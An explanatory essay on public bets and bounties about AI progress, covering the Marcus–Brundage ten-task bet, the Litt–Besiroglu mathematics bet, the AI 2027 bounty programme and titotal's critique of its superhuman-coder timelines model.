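Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post with the answers, although knowledgeable friends assured him it had not. A new exam from autumn 2023 was a better test. Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on it, when 50 was enough for an A. In February 2025, forecasters on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* page gave Caplan a 7% chance of beating Barnett.

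### The bets Elon Musk didn't take

When Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Marcus proposed five tests, of which AI would have to pass at least three. The tests were to understand films, understand novels, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000. Musk did not answer.

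In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit it was an off-the-cuff hunch. But they also called the $500,000 "chump change" for someone so rich. Winning it would have made no difference to him, and answering would have brought his critics more attention.

Silence is informative only if a sincere person would have been much more likely to reply. Suppose Musk would have accepted such an offer 5% of the time if he was sincere and 1% of the time if he was not. He would then have stayed silent 95% of the time if sincere and 99% of the time if not, so someone who had put the chance that he was insincere at 50% should raise it to only 51%.

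Turning down a bet also doesn't mean that the forecast behind it was bad. In early 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* page also listed a 96% forecast that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed feats before 2030, the same threshold and deadline as in the offer to Musk. If the forecasters were right, Musk ignored a bet he would almost certainly have won.

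Similarly, many people who expected early AGI saw Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, but only two accepted it. One reader wondered whether this showed the difference between what people believed and what they said. Barnett's more charitable explanation was that few people had noticed how easy the benchmarks were. Those who declined would have won the bet, so even if they lacked confidence in their forecast, it was correct.

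In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus asked Musk whether he would accept in a letter titled *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, but the letter included no test of what "smarter" meant, so Musk would have had to negotiate one first. He did not take this bet either.

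A refusal to bet would be more informative if the stakes mattered to the person, the conditions matched their own words, and they had already offered to bet at similar odds.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

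They left out physical tasks such as cooking. A panel that both men accept will decide the bet, and may take months to do so. The judges are supposed to judge whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a guide. Nobody needs to have done it, so a task without commercial value can still count. The AI may be somewhat adapted to each task, but ten separate systems would not qualify.

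Marcus and Brundage later amended two of the tasks. Biographies and obituaries now have to match the length and quality of those in *The New York Times*. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task on proofs, they limited it to papers that build on results already in computer-readable libraries, or that need only a little extra reading beyond those libraries. An AI would pass by converting 20 out of 20 such papers from different fields.

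The table gives a rough assessment of each task, a year before the deadline.

| Task | Met by December 2026? | What the judges may have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately | Probably | How to test whether an AI knows when to laugh |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text | Yes | How reliable the answers must be |
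| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Probably | Whether the writing is good enough for *The New York Times* |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Unclear | Which games "almost any" covers |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably | Whether one invented case in many briefs is a failure |
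| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Close | How to show that such a long program has no bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | No clear example | Literary merit |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No clear example | Merit again, without a finished film to watch |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Perhaps | Whether mathematics counts, and how much a person helped |
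| 10. Convert written proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably | Performance on the 20 papers |

The two mathematical entries depend largely on a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced using Anthropic's models in November 2026. The hypothesis extends an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. The people who maintain Lean and its main library verified the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

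An AI that can write a proof of that size can very likely convert an ordinary one, but getting all 20 papers right requires high reliability. An AI that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% would still fail about one time in five.

For task 9, the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a scientific discovery, and whether Alpöge's part in it counts as "little or no human involvement". Their answer could settle the bet. If the tasks marked "yes" or "probably" are all met, Brundage has five, and without a prize-worthy book or screenplay he also needs tasks 4, 6 and 9. If he has an independent 80% chance on each, his chance of getting all three is 51%.

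That is far below what he needs at the odds he gave. If *p* is the chance that AI can do at least eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when

2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 20,000 / 22,000 = 91%

In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. Marcus added a note asking readers not to infer his own beliefs from the odds. He was right that they couldn't, because the odds made his side attractive to anyone who put Brundage's chance below 91%.

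Both men have also promised to donate whoever wins, $20,000 from Brundage and $2,000 from Marcus, so the result decides only which charity gets the money. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning gains him $400. He still breaks even with a 91% chance of winning, but he has only a fifth as much to lose. If he likes both charities equally, the odds aren't evidence of what he believes, and only his reputation depends on the result.

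### A paper good enough for the *Annals*

In March 2025 Besiroglu, who had lost his 2022 bet against rapid progress, bet Litt that AI would produce a top-quality mathematics paper on its own by 2030. Litt thought this unlikely and staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so Besiroglu needed a 25% chance of winning to break even.

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms of the bet. An AI would have until March 2030 to produce number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's best journals. It would get no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would judge the papers himself.

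Litt understood the bet to be about a repeatable ability rather than a single lucky paper, though he said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an AI working alone would probably be enough. He was less sure how to settle the bet if AI could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not others. He intended to favour Besiroglu if the result was unclear. This made it easier to trust him as the judge of his own bet, though Besiroglu still had to rely on his word.

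By February 2026, Litt expected AI to meet the required standard and so expected to lose the bet. His statement in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) described that standard as the level of the "best few papers" of 2025, which sounds harder to reach than the level of an ordinary *Annals* paper.

In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers would have accepted the work for the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical results, and within days Litt conceded the bet, more than three years early.

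Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* quotes the professor as saying that the event he had bet against "still has not happened", though he expected it very soon. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any. Instead, AI was producing excellent work in a small part of mathematics and using its enormous knowledge to make up for skills it still lacked.

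Alpöge announced the Riemann proof about three months later. It was almost exactly the example Litt had given in 2025, although a strict judge might still have asked how much Alpöge contributed and whether the computing cost less than $100,000.

### Words that needed a judge

All six bets combine exact terms with looser ones.

| Bet | Terms that left little to argue about | Terms open to interpretation |
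|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky | A gold medal, with 4.5 hours a day | Whether the AI had to exist before the contest |
| Barnett–Besiroglu | Benchmark scores above fixed percentages | What counts as a Tesla's "major mistake" |
| Alexander–Vitor | Three prompts out of five, ten images each | "Correct in every particular" |
| Caplan–Barnett | Five A's in six exams, one attempt each | How Caplan grades an explanation |
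| Marcus–Brundage | Eight tasks out of ten by the end of 2027 | "Pulitzer-caliber", "almost any", "bug-free" |
| Litt–Besiroglu | A $100,000 limit on computing | "Autonomously", and *Annals* quality |

A numerical threshold still requires judgement if someone has to decide whether each item counts. Alexander and the staff at Surge AI agreed that he needed three pictures out of five, but when they looked at the same images, he counted three and they counted one.

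Benchmark scores avoid this problem, but they can measure the wrong thing. The APPS benchmark's tests were faulty, so an AI could have passed the APPS milestone with programs that did not work. Under the terms of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, it would still have been clear who had won.

Loose wording in a bet does little harm when the result is not close. Gwern could rule for Alexander easily in 2025 because GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes, two more than the bet required. The losers of the other three finished bets conceded without a ruling, and Litt and Barnett did so years before they had to. Marcus and Brundage may need their panel more, since reasonable judges could disagree on three of their ten tasks.

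## The AI 2027 bets and bounties programme

When Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, they offered to bet with people who disagreed and to pay for three kinds of criticism. The scenario leads up to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. The team hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI was heading, and a detailed story gives critics specific claims to reject. For example, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained argued that AI would do well on coding benchmarks long before it could do equally well at real coding work. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that the team had wanted to draw out exactly this sort of disagreement.

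The AI 2027 team pays $100 for finding an error. It pays at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind about an important forecast, but only if the change would have led it to write the scenario substantially differently. A high-quality alternative scenario earns $2,500, and the team gives three examples that would have qualified: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. The price list links to further information but does not itself define an error, name a judge or mention duplicate claims.

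### Payments on record

In the best-documented payment, Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves decided to award the blogger titotal $500 for a long critique of their timelines model.

Prizes for scenarios are harder to trace. The AI Futures Project welcomed Yitzi's scenario, in which outside shocks delay the intelligence explosion, as just what it had hoped for, and discussed its plausibility, but did not say whether the scenario had won anything. Another scenario, the Rogue Replication Timeline, branches off from AI 2027 in mid-2026 and includes several detailed forecasts of its own, which should make it a serious candidate for the $2,500 prize. Its author wrote that they could not afford prizes like the AI Futures Project's, and offered critics sincere appreciation instead.

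It is also hard to tell who found some of the errors. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, assumed that AI would gradually speed up AI research. Suppose research now goes 1.1 times as fast as in 2024, and will go 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. The model was meant to make the extra speed grow by a steady percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, research would go 1 + 0.1 × √75, or 1.87, times as fast as in 2024. But the code made the total speed grow by a steady percentage, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gave 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1), or 3.06.

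This mistake made the model's median about nine months too early. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed it in December 2025, without naming the finder or mentioning a bounty. At the listed price, the finder would have earned about $11 for each month the correction moved the median.

### What a critic can expect to earn

Let *R* be the reward, *q* the critic's chance of getting it, and *c* the cost of the work. A critic who only wants money should take part if

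*q* × *R* > *c*

The table applies this to a critic whose time is worth $50 an hour. The chances of success are guesses.

| Reward | Chance of success | Expected payment | Time this would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for an error | 80% | $80 | About an hour and a half |
| $250 for a changed mind | 10% | $25 | Half an hour |
| $2,500 for a scenario | 30% | $750 | 15 hours |

An hour and a half is enough to check a few figures against their sources, but half an hour is too short to read the timelines forecast properly, and a guaranteed $250 would pay for only five hours. titotal turned the forecast's verbal description into equations, rebuilt its curves and questioned members of the team for weeks. Nobody would do that for these sums alone, so deep criticism has to come from people with other motives, such as curiosity or wanting an audience for their own views.

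Software companies began paying people to find flaws. Rege argues in *The Case for a Bug Bounty in ML* that this changed what work people did, because users who found vulnerabilities had previously had no real incentive to write them up carefully. A $100 payment is too small to have the same effect on forecasting, except perhaps for errors that take minutes to find.

AI Impacts, an older AI forecasting group, varied its payments with quality. It was looking for historical cases of abrupt technological progress and guessed that it would pay about $500 for another example as good as nuclear weapons. It offered $20 to $100 for an example of early action on a risk. This rewards better work, but the critic has to guess how interesting the buyer will find it.

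In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz explained titotal's effort by his view that the way to get thoughtful critiques is to publish a wrong answer at length, listen to the feedback and improve the model. That explanation does not involve prizes. When the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, its next big scenario, in July 2026, it promised to respond to critiques but did not mention paying for them. *AI 2040* recommends a course of action instead of predicting one, so it would also be harder to say what counted as an error.

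### Trivial claims, duplicates and carelessness

Small bounties discourage trivial claims only if making a claim takes some work. Suppose someone uses an AI to produce one plausible error report a minute. If their time is worth $50 an hour, each report costs them 83 cents, so they break even if one report in 120 wins $100. At that success rate, a team that spends ten minutes on each report would spend 20 hours finding one genuine error. A $5 deposit, returned when a claim succeeds, would raise the break-even success rate to about one in 18 and cut the team's reading time per genuine error to about three hours.

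Duplicate reports could also become expensive. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. If one visitor in 10,000 reported the same wrong number, paying each of them $100 would cost about $10,000. Paying only the first, as Knuth and MiroMind do, would cost $100, but each person reporting the error could then expect to earn only about $1 on average. This low expected reward matters little for an obvious mistake, which somebody will probably report for free, but it matters more for one that takes a day to find, because a critic could do the work and earn nothing if someone else reported it first.

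A low bounty could even make a publisher less careful. If a final check costs $2,000 and would catch ten errors, a publisher offering $100 per error would spend less by skipping the check and paying readers $1,000. The AI 2027 team had hundreds of people review the text before publication, including Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, so it evidently cared about more than the cost of bounties.

Paying a bounty for finding an error doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. When titotal published the critique, the AI 2027 website still showed the wrong time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the team had corrected it in later versions of the graph.

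### When the publisher decides

The team has little reason to be unfair about small errors, because refusing a valid $100 claim would save it very little money and could lose it some goodwill. It has more reason to refuse a valid $250 claim, because paying one means admitting that it would have written a substantially different scenario, and the damage to its reputation could matter far more than the $250.

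Even a fair team might rarely pay a bounty to someone who changes its mind, because the scenario follows the most likely course of events. If an argument moved Kokotajlo's median for AGI from 2028 to 2031 but left 2027 as the most likely year, he would have changed his mind a great deal but might still write much the same scenario.

Some valid points are too small to change the story. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre by 15–17%. The team did not dispute this, but replied that the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows by 15–17% in five or six weeks. The team thought tariffs might delay AGI by a few months at most.

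Max Harms liked most of AI 2027 but disagreed with it on many points. He expected several companies to race closely instead of one leading the rest, and to release their advanced models instead of keeping them internal. The team said many of his points were good and briefly answered some. None of these disagreements could be settled by looking something up, so Harms could earn money only by changing the team's mind or by betting.

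The Future Fund had planned a panel of superforecasters for entrants who doubted its impartiality. The AI 2027 price list includes no similar option for critics, but both bets the team confirmed in spring 2025 have outside judges.

### Basch and Kulveit

Diego Basch's bet, at $100 each way, implies a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Lifland's published median was 2030, so by his own forecast the team's side was slightly unfavourable. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, which made the bet about fair. The bet was most favourable by Kokotajlo's forecast, because his median for AGI was 2028 and he expected the superhuman coder to come first.

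Guillermo Rauch, a software entrepreneur, will have to apply a demanding definition. The AI company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, using only 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must also complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 such agents. Whether a company meets the definition depends on its internal budget and staffing, which Rauch may not be able to see. The forecast also counts an AI that the company has built but not released.

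In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. Basch's deadline is 45 months after publication, so the team wins if events move just over half as fast as in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the actual pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. At that pace, the milestone would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028.

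The team's direct forecasts were more cautious. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. This milestone differs slightly from the one in the bet, but Lifland evidently still doubted that AI would meet Basch's deadline. By November 2026 the project expected that an AI able to replace a company's researchers would arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed the work down, so Basch now looks likely to lose.

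The other bet compares two of Kokotajlo's own forecasts. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. According to the announcement, the team gets $800 if the new scenario is as accurate as the old one by April 2028, and Kulveit gets $100 if it is not. The team breaks even at

100 / (100 + 800) = 11%

and Kulveit needs to be at least 89% sure of winning.

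The team member who announced the bet called it "criminal" to offer 8 to 1 odds and thought the team was "basically giving money away to Jan." With the stakes as written, the team would be giving money away only if AI 2027 had less than an 11% chance of matching the old post. The complaint would make more sense if the announcement stated the stakes backwards, because the team would then be risking $800 to win $100 and would need an 89% chance of success to break even.

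The old post set a high standard but got some dates wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the post predicted American limits on chip exports to China for mid-2024 and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy for 2025. Both happened in 2022, with the export limits coming late in the year.

Similar timing problems could decide the bet. If events move at 70–90% of the predicted pace, by April 2028 the world will have reached the point that AI 2027 places between May and December 2027. A judge who cares about what happens and in what order could still call the scenario accurate, but one who checks each prediction against its date would find many of them late.

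The judges will be "some subset" of Mowshowitz, Daniel Eth, the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, and the top three AIs at the time. The announcement does not specify how to measure accuracy, so the choice of judges may matter a great deal.

### One bet, many times over

The team still had a backlog of offers when it confirmed these two bets. It complained that most of the offers were essentially bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027–2028, and that making the same bet repeatedly would get boring.

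Repeating a bet is also financially riskier than betting on unrelated events. If the team makes ten even-money bets of $100 on unrelated events, each with a 50% chance, its total gain or loss will typically be around $316. If all ten bets are on the same event, the team will either win or lose $1,000, and it will learn no more about its forecasting than it would from one bet.

The team asked for conditional bets instead, of the form "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027–2028, X will happen." If there is no explosion, the bet is void and nobody pays. Suppose Ben stakes $100 on X against Ana's $100. Let *e* be the chance of the explosion and *p* the chance of X if it happens. Ben's expected gain is

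*e* × [100 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*)]

This is positive whenever *p* is above 50%, regardless of *e*. Ana and Ben can therefore bet on what an intelligence explosion would be like even if they completely disagree about whether one will happen.

But *e* affects how much the bet is worth. If Ben thinks the explosion has a 50% chance and X would then have a 70% chance, he expects to gain $20. If Ana thinks the explosion has a 5% chance and X would then have a 30% chance, she expects to gain $2. The people who most doubt AI 2027 therefore have the least reason to spend time negotiating a conditional bet. They might also wonder whether $100 would still matter after an intelligence explosion.

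Some predictions in the scenario could support an unconditional bet. For example, the team expects only 4% of Americans to name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polling. Gallup publishes the results, so nobody would have to judge whether an intelligence explosion had happened. The host of AI Explained thought the team was underestimating public discontent. The team replied that AI's most frightening abilities would stay secret and that the poll is hard to move, since only 1% had named climate change the month before.

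### FutureSearch's extra 39 months

The team also got criticism by asking other forecasters for their estimates before publication. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed estimates to *Timelines Forecast*, which printed them beside Lifland's and Jurkovic's. FutureSearch's median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2033.

FutureSearch agreed with the other two on the model's starting point, an AI that matches the best people on RE-Bench. RE-Bench is a set of realistic AI research tasks that take people about eight hours. FutureSearch disagreed about how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to overcome the remaining obstacles. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains the four biggest differences.

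| Obstacle | Lifland and Jurkovic | FutureSearch | FutureSearch's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, complex codebases | 3 months | 11 months | Large changes may need new training methods and synthetic data |
| Working without outside feedback | 4.5 months | 18.3 months | Training relies on tests or ratings, which are slow to produce for long projects |
| Cost and speed | 6.5 months | 13.5 months | Prices will fall about tenfold a year, not fiftyfold |
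| Everything else | 4.3 months | 14.7 months | Teams of AI agents will struggle to communicate and set priorities |

Together these add about 39 months. FutureSearch estimated that AI would take 12.7 months to learn to do longer tasks, a little less than the others' estimates of 18 and 16. Its model gave a median of January 2032, which it moved to November 2033 to allow for factors outside the model. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) suggests these could include government intervention and companies prioritising consumer revenue over automating their own research.

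Unlike a $100 bounty, this showed readers which steps the forecasters disagreed about and by how much, and FutureSearch's dissent could appear without changing anyone's mind. It also took a lot of work by FutureSearch, which used two full-time forecasters, two contractors and Schwarz himself. At $50 an hour, a single day from each of the five would be worth $2,000, or 20 error bounties.

However, FutureSearch had adopted the other authors' method and used their code to test its assumptions. Separate estimates can't reveal a mistake in a shared model, and the bug that shifted the forecast by nine months probably affected FutureSearch's dates too. The organisers of the Red Team Challenge refused to make their critics co-authors, because a co-author wants the work published. FutureSearch was a co-author, and Schwarz praised the other forecasts as "excellently done", but FutureSearch still publicised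 its disagreements prominently.

Six months later, FutureSearch (2025) said it had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. That is roughly right for Jurkovic, whose median was about three years away, compared with more than eight for FutureSearch. Lifland's median was about five years away, so FutureSearch's was less than twice as far off as his. After the rapid progress of 2026, FutureSearch's date looks too late.

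### Five thousand dollars for comments

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, paid for discussion instead of corrections. It published two scenarios of its own. In one, people get many of the benefits of AGI from powerful AI tools that do not act autonomously. In the other, development is decentralised and favours defensive technologies. Metaculus posted forecasting questions about milestones in both, and Foresight offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them.

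That is an average of $625 per winner. If 40 equally good commenters took part, each could expect $125, compared with $25 for trying to change the AI 2027 team's mind in the example above. Commenters did not have to persuade Foresight that its scenarios were wrong, which would have been difficult because Foresight Institute's *Two New AI Futures Mapped Out* describes them as starting points for critique, "not predictions or endorsements."

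Because the comments were judged against each other, Foresight knew its costs in advance and did not have to decide whether any argument had changed its mind. But it would have had to pay even if all the comments were weak. A fluent commenter could also win with an argument that turned out to be wrong, since many milestones were years away.

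## The critique that earned $500, and what it changed

In June 2025, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* examined the model behind AI 2027's date for the superhuman coder. The blogger, a computational physicist, had planned to ignore the scenario until a video about it drew millions of views. The model has only about 300 lines of code, but the critique was almost as long as the forecast's own write-up.

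The forecast came in two versions, and titotal spent most of the critique on the simpler one. That version extends the past trend in METR's 80% time horizons until it reaches the horizon at which the forecaster thinks an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose 10 years of human work and Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortens the whole period because AI is expected to speed up AI research along the way. Running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs gives a spread of dates.

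### From 15 minutes to infinity in 45 months

The main dispute was about the shape of the trend. Lifland put a 45% weight on a superexponential curve, meaning one that grows faster than an exponential. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. The time needed for *n* doublings is

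4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

The forecast's write-up described this rule in words, and titotal turned it into an equation for the horizon after *t* months:

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^−6.58

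If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon after 36 months is about 5 working years. After 40 months it is about 240 working years, and after 44 months about 9 million. After 45 months the bracket is negative and the equation no longer gives a meaningful horizon. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number, −2542 − 11372i.

The calculation of the 45 months does not use the starting horizon. Peter Johnson had noticed this earlier (titotal credits him by what is apparently his Reddit name, mambo-12345). He reran the full model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

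The table shows why such an enormous change has so little effect on the disputed curve. It gives the time to reach Lifland's 10-year threshold, excluding any speed-up from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

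The second AI needs 36 more doublings, but on the superexponential curve they cost it only eight months.

A curve with a 45% weight also strongly affects the model's median. Lifland gave another 45% to an ordinary exponential and 10% to slower growth. If every superexponential run finishes before every other run, the median comes from the fastest 11% or so of the exponential runs, because it takes only another 5 percentage points to get from 45% to 50%. Yet the original model treated the 10% reduction as a fixed number, and titotal found no good reason for it. A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a useful approximation for a few years, as titotal accepted, but the forecasters would need evidence that this one is.

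### Backwards to 2022

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. The part that speeds up AI research implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. titotal blamed the equation. The team later traced the mismatch to the bug that had made its median about nine months too early, and the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* thanks titotal for pointing it out.

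Another objection was to how AI 2027 was publicized. Its website had a graph of time horizons rising to superhuman levels by 2027. Scott Alexander presented a version of the graph as AI 2027's prediction, but titotal learned from Lifland that the model had not produced the curve. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The graph also left out METR's two earliest data points, for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

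The AI Futures Project later found that even the 15% was wrong, because the code applied it to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. The project apologised but argued that the graph had understated its case. In 2025 the drawn curve was above the model's central path, so new results that matched the curve were ahead of the model. That answers the charge that the graph made the forecast look better than it was, but readers still could not tell that the graph was a rough sketch.

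The second version of the forecast began with RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores, assuming that scores would level off at 2.0, a third above the best human's 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out only just above the existing scores, which would mean that no superhuman coder ever arrives. Lifland replied that it made no sense to accept a ceiling of 0.5 when reference solutions already scored 1.0. He was right, but the result also shows that the scores contained very little information about where they would level off.

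The simulation turned out not to use the fitted curve. Each forecaster had entered a date based on their own judgement, and these dates differed considerably from the curve's. titotal first thought the write-up had omitted the dates and called this a falsehood, but then found them in one of its tables, apologised and withdrew the word "falsehood".

The broadest objection was that METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six possible futures from the same data, with superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in ten years, or never. The AI Futures Project praised this part, saying it would have fit well on its own blog.

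### Three mistakes and $500

Lifland had checked a draft of the critique for factual errors. He then replied publicly for himself and Kokotajlo and accepted three mistakes: the graph did not represent the model well, the RE-Bench dates did not fit the forecast's own time horizons, and one argument for the superexponential curve was wrong.

That argument was about the delay between training a model and releasing it, which had shrunk from perhaps seven months for GPT-4 to about one for a newer model. If so, the two models were finished about six months further apart than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looked. The forecasters had thought the shorter delay strengthened the case for accelerating progress.

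Lifland rejected most of the other criticisms. He saw nothing wrong with modelling things for which there was little data, or with adjusting a fitted curve by judgement. He defended the weight the model gave to superexponential growth, and thought the model was probably the "least bad" one available. He and Kokotajlo invited critics to build a better one. titotal declined, saying that an alternative would probably be just as shaky.

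They awarded titotal $500 under the bounty programme. This figure does not follow from the price list. Three errors at $100 each would come to $300. Two changed minds at $250 each would come to $500, but Lifland and Kokotajlo had just said they still disagreed with titotal on the core points. Lifland described the money as a sign of appreciation, so they probably chose a round sum. The AI Futures Project later disclosed that Johnson had also received $500.

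In his first reply, Lifland wrote that the criticisms were not strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly, but he later added a note saying that they plausibly would. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project had calculated the effect on the simpler model, using Lifland's inputs. Addressing all the problems that titotal and Johnson had raised, plus a few small ones the team had found itself, moved the model's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. It also lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A $100 bet at even odds on a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would have an expected gain of $10 under the original model and an expected loss of $40 under the corrected one.

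The two critics, who were paid $1,000 in total, moved the model's forecast by 27 months. Fixing titotal's bug accounted for nine of those months.

Lifland had much less reason to change his own forecast. His median was already 2030, later than either version of the model, because he suspected that whatever the model left out would mostly cause delays. The corrections brought the model close to what he already believed, so a critic could have found every bug in the code and still not changed his mind, which was the condition for earning $250.

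### Should the curve reach infinity?

On the central question, the critique moved the AI Futures Project in the opposite direction. The team agreed that its original case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but after more thought it decided that the curve should have had more than a 45% weight.

Its first argument is that time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if companies can build an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. A task's length is the time people need for it, so there would be no longest task for such an AI, and its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity in a finite time. METR's own researchers had made the same argument.

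titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, because a person with unlimited time could accomplish an extraordinary amount. But on the team's definition the AI also gets more time and computing power for longer tasks. Lifland imagined human programmers sped up 100 times. Suppose a programmer succeeds at some very long task only 2% of the time. The fast version could make 100 attempts in the same period, and if the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. That is above the 80% the horizon requires. The example does assume that the programmer can recognise a success, and that the attempts do not all fail for the same reason.

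Even if the argument is sound, it gives little indication of when the curve should bend. A horizon could grow exponentially for another decade and turn upwards only near the end. The team's second argument addresses this. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes skill at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which carries over between long projects. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought anyone who can reliably sustain an effort for a year has solved most of what makes a ten-year effort hard.

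titotal expected the reverse for language models. An amateur can get through a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience, and there is far less material about long jobs for an AI to learn from. In the discussion that followed, titotal pointed out that near its end the curve goes from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Hardly any new data or computing power could arrive in that time. An AI working 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years just to finish one of the 1,000-year tasks.

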